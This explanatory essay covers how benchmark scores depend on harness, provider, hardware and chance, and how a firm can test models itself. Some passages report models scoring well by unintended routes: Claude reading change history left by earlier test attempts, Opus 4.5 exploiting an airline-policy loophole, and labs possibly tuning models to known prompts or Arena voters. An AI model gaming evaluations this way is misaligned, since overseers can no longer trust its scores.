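Leaderboards rarely show how much of a score is due to the model rather than the harness. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for example, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) therefore looked at the models and harnesses that had each appeared in several combinations, both on that leaderboard and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in ability, and the harness for 5% to 14%.

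A much better model will therefore usually score higher in any harness. But the SWE-bench data run from October 2023 to September 2026, and models that far apart in age differ greatly. Two models that Larkfield might choose between this month differ much less, so the harness could matter as much as the model. When Bulut predicted the score of an untried combination of model and harness from their separate results, the prediction was off by four to seven points on average. That error is as large as many of the leads buyers care about, and Bulut advises developers to test a model in the harness they will use.

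### Prompts and sampling

GPQA Diamond needs no harness, since the model only answers multiple-choice questions. Even so, the public programs for running it differ in how they word the instructions and in temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. One popular program sets the temperature to 0 by default, and two programs from OpenAI set it to 0.5 and 1.0.

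Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to run, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test had only 198 questions, so those differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings. For a modern reasoning model on a simple test, prompt wording is a minor concern.

Temperature can matter more for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, a coding model unrelated to Datacurve's similarly named benchmark. In one harness, it solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored about 64% at both temperatures tested.

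Users of Moonshot AI's Kimi models kept reporting odd benchmark scores. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traced a significant portion of these scores to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces the right settings when the model is reasoning.

### The interface

Developers' software sends requests to a model through a programming interface, or API. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so a team can switch models without rewriting much code. But the standard format has no place for sending a model's earlier reasoning back to it.

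Losing earlier reasoning is a problem for models that alternate between reasoning and tool calls. Suppose Larkfield's agent works out that a cracked table qualifies for a refund but the lamp in the same order doesn't. If the interface drops that reasoning, the agent has to work it out again when the customer replies, and it may reach a different answer.

MiniMax (2025) reports that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench with its earlier reasoning preserved and 64 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was only 2.2 points. A developer whose format drops the earlier reasoning could therefore see nearly normal results on code and not suspect that the same mistake was making a refund agent perform much worse.

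MiniMax tested only its own model, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it recommends its own API in the same post. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has reported a smaller effect for its models, up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses format.

### The provider

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any provider can run it. To test how much the choice of provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. The models were gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Each score was the average of four runs. It also ran GLM-4.6 on τ-bench's shop tasks.

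The provider affected the score of every model, often for mundane reasons. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned answers that were empty or cut off, in some cases because they allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon's service did not get the correct effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, which passed on the requests, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

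Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. For the scores on its website, it normally resolves errors before scoring. Counting errors as failures can understate the model's ability, but it is sensible for judging a provider, because a customer waiting for a refund gets no help whether the model or the provider fails. Still, a benchmark sends many requests in a short time, so a small shop would probably hit rate limits less often. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

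Providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, the newer model, than the established Qwen3. The software that runs a new model tends to have bugs at release, which providers fix over the following weeks. But evaluators and developers are most eager to test a model just after its release, when a poor result is most likely to be the provider's fault.

Such results can change quickly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an August 2025 test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per provider on problems from a mathematics competition. Most providers scored 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because it was using an old version of its serving software that ignored the effort setting and ran everything at medium. Microsoft fixed this, and by August 20 Azure had also reached 93.3%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came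 from a company that sells compressed versions of models, so its customers were not using the original model.

Such differences persisted in 2026. Moonshot AI compared its service with other companies' and found that differences were "widespread". It released six checks for providers along with its Kimi K2.6 model, which take about 15 hours to run on two large servers. Moonshot AI benefits if customers distrust its competitors, but it has published most of the checks, so competitors can run those too.

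The software that runs a model can affect its answers, even with identical settings. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in five software frameworks with random sampling turned off. One framework shifted a small Llama model's scores by 5.5 points on average, while a small Gemma model's scores hardly changed. All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the effects on frontier models may be larger or smaller.

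### Why tool calling is so sensitive to the provider

A language model reads and writes only text. Before it can call a tool, the provider's software has to combine the conversation and the list of tools into one text, using a pattern called a chat template and markers that the model learned in training. When the model writes a tool call, another program, the parser, has to find it in the text and turn it into a structured request.

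A small formatting error in an ordinary answer may do no harm, because a person can still read it. But if the error makes a parser discard a refund request, the payment system can't process the refund.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case of this in detail. vLLM is a widely used program for running open models. An engineer sent the same set of about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2 on vLLM that Moonshot AI had sent to its own service. Moonshot AI's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM produced 218.

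There were three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often carried on with plain text instead of replying or calling a tool.
- Where an earlier message was empty, vLLM inserted a scrap of program code into the conversation, which confused the model.
- The parser threw away calls whose labels were slightly wrong, such as `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`.

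After repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. More than 300 others were still invalid, including some to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot AI's service has a component that prevents such calls, which vLLM lacked at the time. Both ran the same weights, but a developer comparing them would have found that the model used tools reliably on Moonshot AI's service and could barely use them on vLLM.

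These faults are also easy to mistake for a decision by the model. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) points out that a mismatched parser can return a normal response with an empty list of tool calls, just as if the model had chosen not to call anything. vLLM recognized none of the calls from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older coding model, with the standard parser, but 196 out of 200 with a matching template and parser. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, rejected tool requests for two models before the requests reached them.

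If Larkfield tried an open model that never issued a refund, it should read the raw output before rejecting the model. The model might have written the refund request correctly and the parser might have missed it.

### Hardware and time limits

A coding agent also needs a computer to install software, run tests and start other programs, all of which take memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on how much this affects scores.

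Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both a guarantee and a strict limit, so it shut down an agent's workspace, called a container, as soon as the container exceeded it. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated brief spikes.

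Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six configurations, from the strict resource limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score rose unevenly, by six points in total.

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level hardly changed the score, although far fewer containers crashed, because most of the agents in the crashed containers had been heading for a wrong solution anyway. Removing the limit entirely lowered the crash rate by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost four. Even if every crash avoided had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

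One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software. This works if there is plenty of memory, but with a tight limit, the container runs out before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and succeed either way. So a test with tight limits rewards agents that use few resources, while one with generous limits rewards agents that make good use of what they have. Either test could suit Larkfield, depending on the machines its coding agent will run on.

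The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Both experiments used Claude models, and the effect went in the same direction for several of them. Anthropic thinks this holds for other companies' models too, but it has not tested those rigorously.

Time limits can also affect scores. Dan and colleagues gave agents 50 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs. It still passed 65 of those, because the evaluators graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. The Center for AI Safety had allowed 100 minutes on the original benchmark. Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this.

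### Chance

Scores would vary even if every setting were identical. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of these 12 combinations through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

A temperature of 0 should make a model choose the same words every time, but it didn't remove the variation. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, which is occasionally enough to change a token. One different token can change everything an agent does afterwards. On one Django task, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and later inserted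 its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

The range across ten runs slightly exaggerates the problem for someone comparing two scores. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so if two equally good models each had one run, their scores would differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a real two-point improvement would take about nine runs of each agent, but most publishers of agent scores do only one.

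The models in this study were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, and none of them solved much more than 64% of the tasks on average. Current frontier models' scores probably vary less on the same benchmark, since random variation is smaller when a score is close to 100%. On harder benchmarks, where even the best models fail about half the tasks, the variation could be as large as in this study.

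Repeating a test doesn't reveal every kind of error, either. Ten runs in the same harness with the same faulty parser would produce similar scores, all of them wrong.

### A common harness or each maker's own product?

An evaluator can test every model in the same harness or run each in its maker's own product. With a common harness, a difference in scores can't come from one model having better tools, and others can repeat the test more easily. Bulut's results suggest that a common harness gives a fairly good ranking overall. For 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, estimates of ability from other harnesses had a correlation of 0.95 with ability in the Terminus-2 harness, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

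A common harness still favors some models over others. GPT-5.4 nano lost almost 15 points in Terminus-2, which gives models only a command line. Hardly anyone who uses OpenAI's models for coding would choose that setup. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem on SWE-bench Verified by including two file-editing tools in its harness, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, but this helps those two companies' models more than anyone else's.

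Running each model in its maker's product gives a better idea of what a subscriber to Claude Code or Codex will get, but nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the model. Makers may also adjust a harness until it does well on a particular benchmark, which wouldn't help a customer with different work.

Epoch AI thinks a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what AI can do at its best requires the leading products. Since February 2026 it has offered both kinds of result for SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues mostly use the makers' products for Claude and GPT models and a simple common harness for the others. They report each score for a "system", which is a combination of model, effort level and harness.

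If Larkfield's engineers buy a finished coding product, they should look for scores from that product. Larkfield's refund agent runs in a harness the company wrote itself, so no published score applies to it. The team could reasonably use scores from a common harness to choose candidates, but it would have to try those models in its own software.

### What a score needs to disclose

Readers can compare two scores only if they can check that the scores came from similar tests. So the publisher has to name the exact model version, the effort level, the harness and its version, the prompt, and the sampling settings. For an open model, it should also name the provider and the interface. For an agent, it should give the limits on time, tokens and memory, and say whether going over the memory limit ends the attempt. If a second model plays the customer, as in τ-bench, or grades the answers, the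 publisher should name that model too. Epoch AI warns that this choice can also have a sizable effect.

Publishers also run different numbers of tasks from the same benchmark. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks wouldn't run properly on their systems. Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out a few tasks usually changes the score little, but a publisher should report how many it left out, whether it counted crashes as failures, the number of runs, and the margin of error.

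Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified is a good example of how to document a benchmark. It describes the prompt, tools, token limits and excluded tasks, and keeps a numbered history of changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It retested the main models and removed the older results from its default chart. Without that record, readers might have thought the models had improved.

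Few scores come with this much detail, so Anthropic suggests being skeptical of any lead of less than three points on an agent benchmark until the configurations are documented and matched. It reasons that moderate differences in memory can move a score by almost two points, and that ordinary statistical uncertainty adds another one or two.

Three points is a low threshold because it allows for hardware and chance but not for a different harness, which changed some models' scores by 15 points, or a different interface, which changed one model's score by 23. Even so, it would rule out many of the comparisons in announcements. The top three models in Cognition's DeepSWE table are less than two points apart, so Larkfield should treat them as tied unless it can confirm that they were given the same test.

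## What can informal testing show?

Larkfield's engineers could ignore the scores and work with a new model for a few days. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog covers most major model releases, did this with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and learned less than he expected.

### A weekend with Opus 4.5

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, describes using a preview of the model in Claude Code over a weekend to restructure sqlite-utils, his software for working with databases. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on changes to 39 files, which added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173. When the preview ended with a few issues still open, Willison went back to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

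Willison still thought Opus 4.5 was excellent, but he couldn't say his work had shown a meaningful difference between the models. Six weeks later, he called GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "an inflection point" that made many harder coding problems solvable (Willison, 2026). If that judgment is right, he had missed a large improvement during two days of serious work.

The most likely reason is that both models could do the work, so it couldn't show which was more capable, as with a saturated benchmark. Sonnet also had an advantage because it got the last few issues, in code that Opus had already reorganized.

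Users also adapt to a model's weaknesses. Someone who knows that a model tends to go off track on long tasks will give it shorter ones and explain more when its output seems confused. The work may then go as fast as it would with a better model, because the user is compensating for the weaker one.

Chance affects informal tests even more than benchmarks, because a few days' work contains few tasks. Suppose a new model completes 90% of an engineer's tasks without help and the old one completes 80%. If the engineer gives each model ten tasks, the old model will do at least as well as the new one 38% of the time.

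### Why a better model can be hard to notice

Sean Goedecke, another programmer, argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that this problem is general. Makers always release a model with benchmarks on which it wins, so good scores are weak evidence of quality. Trick questions used to expose weak models, but models are now too strong for the obvious ones. An overall impression of how smart a model is might be accurate, but people could easily fool themselves. In his view, the dependable method is to give the model a problem the tester is already working on. This takes time because the tester has to engage with the problem to judge the solution. The general reaction to GPT-5 was very negative when it came out, but three months later Goedecke preferred its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it got more of the hard problems right.

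Goedecke compares judging models to judging chess programs. A weak player would lose to both a program from the early 1980s and a modern one, and might conclude that chess programs had stopped improving. Similarly, people may stop noticing progress in models that are already better than they are.

The comparison is incomplete, because the weak player could have the two programs play each other and count the wins without understanding the moves. Developers can also count things, such as how often they have to stop and correct an agent.

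In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Martin Alderson writes that he at first saw "absolutely no difference" between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With longer use, he realized that he had stopped interrupting Opus. It could work for an hour or more without going badly wrong, and it finished complex data analysis that he would have had to supervise closely with Sonnet. This is more informative than a general feeling because it concerns a specific behavior. But Alderson gives no tally, and his estimate that agents now work about five times as long before failing is also an impression.

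Longer use can also make people too enthusiastic. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) recalls starting wildly ambitious projects over the holidays after the November releases. One was a slow, buggy version of JavaScript that nobody needed, and he has since retired quite a few others. Because the models could build these things, it was easy to forget to ask whether they were worth building.

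Developers' impressions are also not independent of one another. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) likewise dates a turning point to November 2025, and Fowler recalls giving up writing code by hand around then without realizing it. But Fowler also quotes Willison's description of the change. When developers read the same blogs, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same verdict separately.

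### Saved failures

Willison recommends keeping a list of tasks that earlier models failed, a tip he got from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. If a new model succeeds at one of them, the user has found a concrete improvement. The list avoids the main weakness of Willison's weekend of testing because the old model can't easily do these tasks.

The list of tasks that models fail gets shorter as models improve. Willison once had many tasks just beyond the best models' reach, but newer models gradually solved them, and by November 2025 he was "embarrassingly lacking" in replacements. New ones take longer to find because the remaining failures tend to involve bigger or subtler work. Larkfield would have less trouble finding tests for its refund agent, since customers will keep running into new failures, but someone has to record them.

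The list could make a new model look better than it is. Suppose it holds 20 conversations that the current model got wrong, but would get each right half the time. On a second run, the same model would get about ten right. A new model that also got ten right would look like a big improvement without being any better, so the team needs to run both models on the list. In July 2026, Willison released smevals, a tool that can run a small set of tasks on several models and keep the results. The team also can't use the list to find regressions, because it leaves out everything the current model did well.

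Willison would like makers to publish prompts that failed on their previous model and succeed on the new one. He writes that one such prompt would excite him much more than a gain of a few percent on a benchmark. Larkfield could at least learn from it what kind of work had improved. But makers would choose flattering examples and would have little reason to publish prompts on which the new model does worse.

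Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, came closer to a balanced comparison in October 2026. According to Willison, he commented that the new GPT-6.1 Terra was probably better than the company's larger models at technical communication, similar at using a computer, and a bit worse at most other things. Sanders gave no example prompts, but his comment could help a buyer more than many tables of scores.

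### A pelican on a bicycle

Willison is best known for asking every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write the drawing as SVG, which is code that describes shapes, so it must work out where the wheels, pedals and feet go. He chose the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and he assumed no company would train a model to do something so silly.

The test is quick and cheap. At low reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a pelican in seven seconds for less than a tenth of a cent. The test can also reveal faults unrelated to drawing. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used up its 128,000 tokens, at a cost of $1.28, without producing a picture. One level lower, it drew a good pelican for less than six cents.

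The pelican test has become much less useful for ranking models, because drawing skill no longer tracks general ability as it apparently once did. In April 2026, a small Qwen model running on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, and he concluded that the test had reached its limits.

Labs may also train their models on a famous prompt. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a lab that did this would be caught, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. Castillo (2026) tested this in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* by having seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times. Another model graded the 1,008 pictures. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for how hard each animal and vehicle is to draw, Castillo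 found no model with a statistically significant advantage on that combination.

This is good evidence against blatant cheating, but the margins of error were about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so a small advantage could have escaped notice. The experiment also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on such drawings in general, and Willison says that Google's staff have worked on SVG specifically. Three months later, Haiku 5.5 called the prompt "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test" at the start of its reasoning. The model could have learned that from the many web pages about the pelican, without special training. Willison also gave it a new subject, an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

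### Comparing answers side by side

Giving two models the same task at the same time removes the differences in difficulty that affected Willison's weekend. Hiding the models' names also keeps testers from favoring the newer one just because they expect it to be better. Larkfield could send ten old customer messages to two models and have someone in customer service pick the better reply to each, without knowing which model wrote which.

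Small samples are still a problem. If the models were equally good, the new one would win at least seven of the ten comparisons about 17% of the time. Some outputs are also hard to compare. Goedecke imagines one model putting the pelican's feet correctly on the pedals while another adds spokes to the wheels, and asks which is better. A person comparing two refund replies could judge their tone and clarity, but not whether either agent had sent the money.

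### How votes become a ranking

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, makes this kind of comparison on a huge scale. A visitor to the website types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would reward models that had faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

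P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

With thousands of votes, chance matters much less than in an office trial. The prompts are also new and varied, so they are harder to memorize than a fixed set of questions. But the votes measure which answers visitors like, and visitors may like a confident but wrong answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can be fitted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

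### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favoring a few large companies. Analyzing data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, they found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result through luck, as it does with reasoning settings. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which could help them train models to win votes. In an experiment, training a model largely on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts. Finally, 205 models had disappeared from the comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

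Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test multiple versions, and that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes. Arena is right about ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company could gain on the real leaderboard. Arena also said that open models' share of the leaderboard was 40.9%, not the 8.8% in the critique. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those with only their weights published. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

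The two sides disagree more about how much luck can raise a score. Cohere submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena pointed out that this difference was within the margins of error, which were ±27 points for the first score. But with margins that wide, a developer can gain by testing many versions and picking the best score. The luckiest of 27 equally good versions would score about 28 points too high on average. Arena estimates a much smaller benefit, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks toward zero as people vote on the released model.

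Arena is probably right that the benefit fades, since early luck doesn't carry over to new votes. The benefit could still change which company gets to announce first place. Even a 28-point lead would mean winning only 54% of votes, which is a weak reason for a buyer to switch models, whether or not the lead is genuine.

A more serious problem with Llama 4's ranking was that developers who relied on it would have got a model that the voters hadn't judged. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customized to appeal to voters, and released a different version for download. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

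Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, still allow companies to test several versions of a model privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted a public limit on the number of versions and a ban on hiding scores. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. It also publishes the code that calculates the rankings and, as the researchers had recommended, a list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it releases.

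### Feeling faster and being faster

None of these methods shows how far people's impressions differ from measured results. The best evidence on that comes from METR's trials of whether AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

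The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't directly show how well people can compare two models. But the participants were experts working on code they knew well, and they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. The difference in speed between two current models may well be smaller and harder to notice.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger.

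The second trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back certain tasks, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. Others found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. Larkfield's engineers would have the same problem if they tried to time two coding agents.

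METR has since surveyed people about their gains from AI. It considers surveys cheap and useful, but warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026). An engineer can probably report correctly that a new agent wrote the tests without being asked, but their claim to be 30% faster deserves much less trust.

### When an impression is good evidence

An impression is most reliable when the difference is large and visible. Alderson saw at once that Gemini 3 Pro designed better-looking web pages than other models, which tended to produce plain ones full of emojis. A developer can also notice without a statistical test that a model returns no answer at its highest setting.

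One bad result can also be enough to reject a model for a particular job. If Larkfield's new agent refunds $235 in a trial without a person's approval, the team knows the agent can break the rule. Good results prove much less, because after 20 conversations without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, or 56 failures in Larkfield's 400 daily requests.

The coding agent suits informal testing better than the refund agent does, because the engineers read its work anyway. They could choose the old or new model at random for each task and note every time they had to step in. After a few weeks, they could compare the counts for each model with their own impressions. The counts would show only fairly large differences, and they would leave out faults the engineers overlooked.

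An afternoon of chatting with the refund agent would show whether it was polite, quick and able to find an order. It would probably not reveal a mistake that happens once in a hundred refunds, which would affect about four Larkfield customers a day.

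## What does it take for a team to build its own test?

An in-house test is a set of tasks and scoring rules that a team builds from its own work and keeps private. With one, Larkfield could run two models on the same hundred refund requests and check every result, which nobody could do by chatting with the models for an afternoon. The software is fairly simple. It is harder to decide what counts as a correct refund and to collect enough cases to tell two good models apart.

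### Collecting cases

Teams often put off building a test because they think they need hundreds of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide based on the company's own work and its customers', recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams can find tasks in their support queue, bug reports, and the checks they already do by hand before a release. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an article by one of the company's developer advocates, asks for only five to ten common tasks. These should be moderately difficult, so that they show differences between the models.

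Since a list of past failures can't reveal regressions, Larkfield also needs requests that the current agent handles well. Anthropic suggests keeping these in a separate set that a working agent should pass nearly every time.

Some cases should also call for no action. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A test with only weather questions would reward an agent that searches for everything. Similarly, if every case in Larkfield's test called for a refund, an agent that refunds everybody might get the top score.

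A first version might have 50 cases: 20 past failures, 20 ordinary requests picked at random from the logs, and 10 requests the agent should refuse. The team should report the pass rate for each group separately. Failures make up 40% of this test but only about 5% of Larkfield's real requests, so the overall pass rate would poorly predict how the agent will do with customers.

Each case consists of what the customer knows and wants, and the order and policy as they stood that day, with invented names and addresses. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer reports the cracked leg 31 days after ordering but 26 days after delivery. Two people in customer service may well disagree about when the 30 days begin, and Larkfield would have to settle that before grading the case. Someone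 should also work through each case by hand to prove that a correct solution exists and that the graders accept it. Anthropic has found that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

### Defining a correct refund

Like τ-bench, Larkfield's test should check the shop's records instead of relying on what the agent says it did. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy.

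For the $140 side table with the cracked leg, Larkfield could divide the grading like this:

| Requirement | Grader |
|---|---|
| The records show one refund of $140 to the customer's card and no other change | Program that compares databases |
| A person approved any refund above $200 | Program that searches the tool calls |
| The agent's messages give the right amount | Program that searches the text |
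| The explanation is clear and polite | Model judge |

Anthropic warns against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't think of. Its own example still requires certain calls, because inspecting only the final records could miss an agent that skipped the identity check. Larkfield should test for the steps its policy requires and let the agent choose the others.

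Anthropic also recommends partial credit, reasoning that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers improve an agent, but it is riskier for choosing a model, because an agent that refunds the wrong amount could still score well, as it could on MCP-Atlas.

Before trusting a score, the team should find out what an agent that does nothing would get. Researchers at the software company EPAM recommend this in *Beyond Leaderboards* after testing an agent that translates database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL, a free one. An empty translation outscored the agent on every headline measure they had published. One measure compared what the original code and the translation printed. Eleven of the first 20 originals printed nothing, so an empty translation matched them.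 In Larkfield's test, an agent that never touched the records would pass the database check on all ten cases that call for a refusal.

Every attempt also needs a fresh copy of the shop's records. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude got an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts. Both candidates should run in Larkfield's real harness and face the same simulated customer.

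### Reading what the agent did

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Someone at Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and in a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the records behind it.

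EPAM's researchers read all 61 translations marked as failures in one run and found that only 27 were wrong. Another 14 correctly raised the same error as the original code, 8 had test inputs that Oracle rejects too, 8 ran into limits of the test software, and 4 had nothing to translate. On another occasion, a network outage produced 109 "failures". A team testing a new model during such an outage could easily blame the model.

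Teams also need to read the outputs marked as successes. In one run, the translation agent's own checks accepted 114 of 216 pieces of code. When the researchers compared the results with a real Oracle database, 25 of the 114 were wrong or impossible to verify.

A reader may also find that the agent did something the test's designers hadn't considered. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the loophole a better solution for the user. Larkfield's accountant might object to an agent that finds loopholes in the refund policy.

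### Holding some cases back

Engineers who read failures will adjust the prompt until those cases pass, which raises the score even if the agent hasn't got better at requests it hasn't seen. *Beyond Leaderboards* therefore describes a set of support tasks that a team can split into three parts: one to learn from, one to check proposed changes, and one that stays locked until the end. If Larkfield had 150 cases, it could lock 50 away until it was about to decide. If an agent then passed 95% of the open cases and 80% of the locked ones, part of its score on the open cases would probably come from a prompt that fits them too closely.

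Prompts can also bias a comparison toward the current model, because the team wrote them for it. EPAM's researchers had three models sort 40 messages by what the sender wanted. When they reworded the category descriptions, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose by 4.6 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell by 3.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5's didn't change. Those differences amount to only one or two messages, so they are weak evidence. Still, it would be fairer to spend equal effort adjusting the prompt for each candidate on the open cases, and then compare the candidates on the locked ones.

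### How many cases are enough

When two models attempt the same cases, the ones that both pass or both fail don't help to show which model is better. Only the disagreements do. Let s be the share of cases on which exactly one model succeeds, d the difference between the pass rates, and n the number of cases. Give each case +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is d and the average of their squares is s, so their variance is s − d². That gives:

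standard error of d = √((s − d²) / n)

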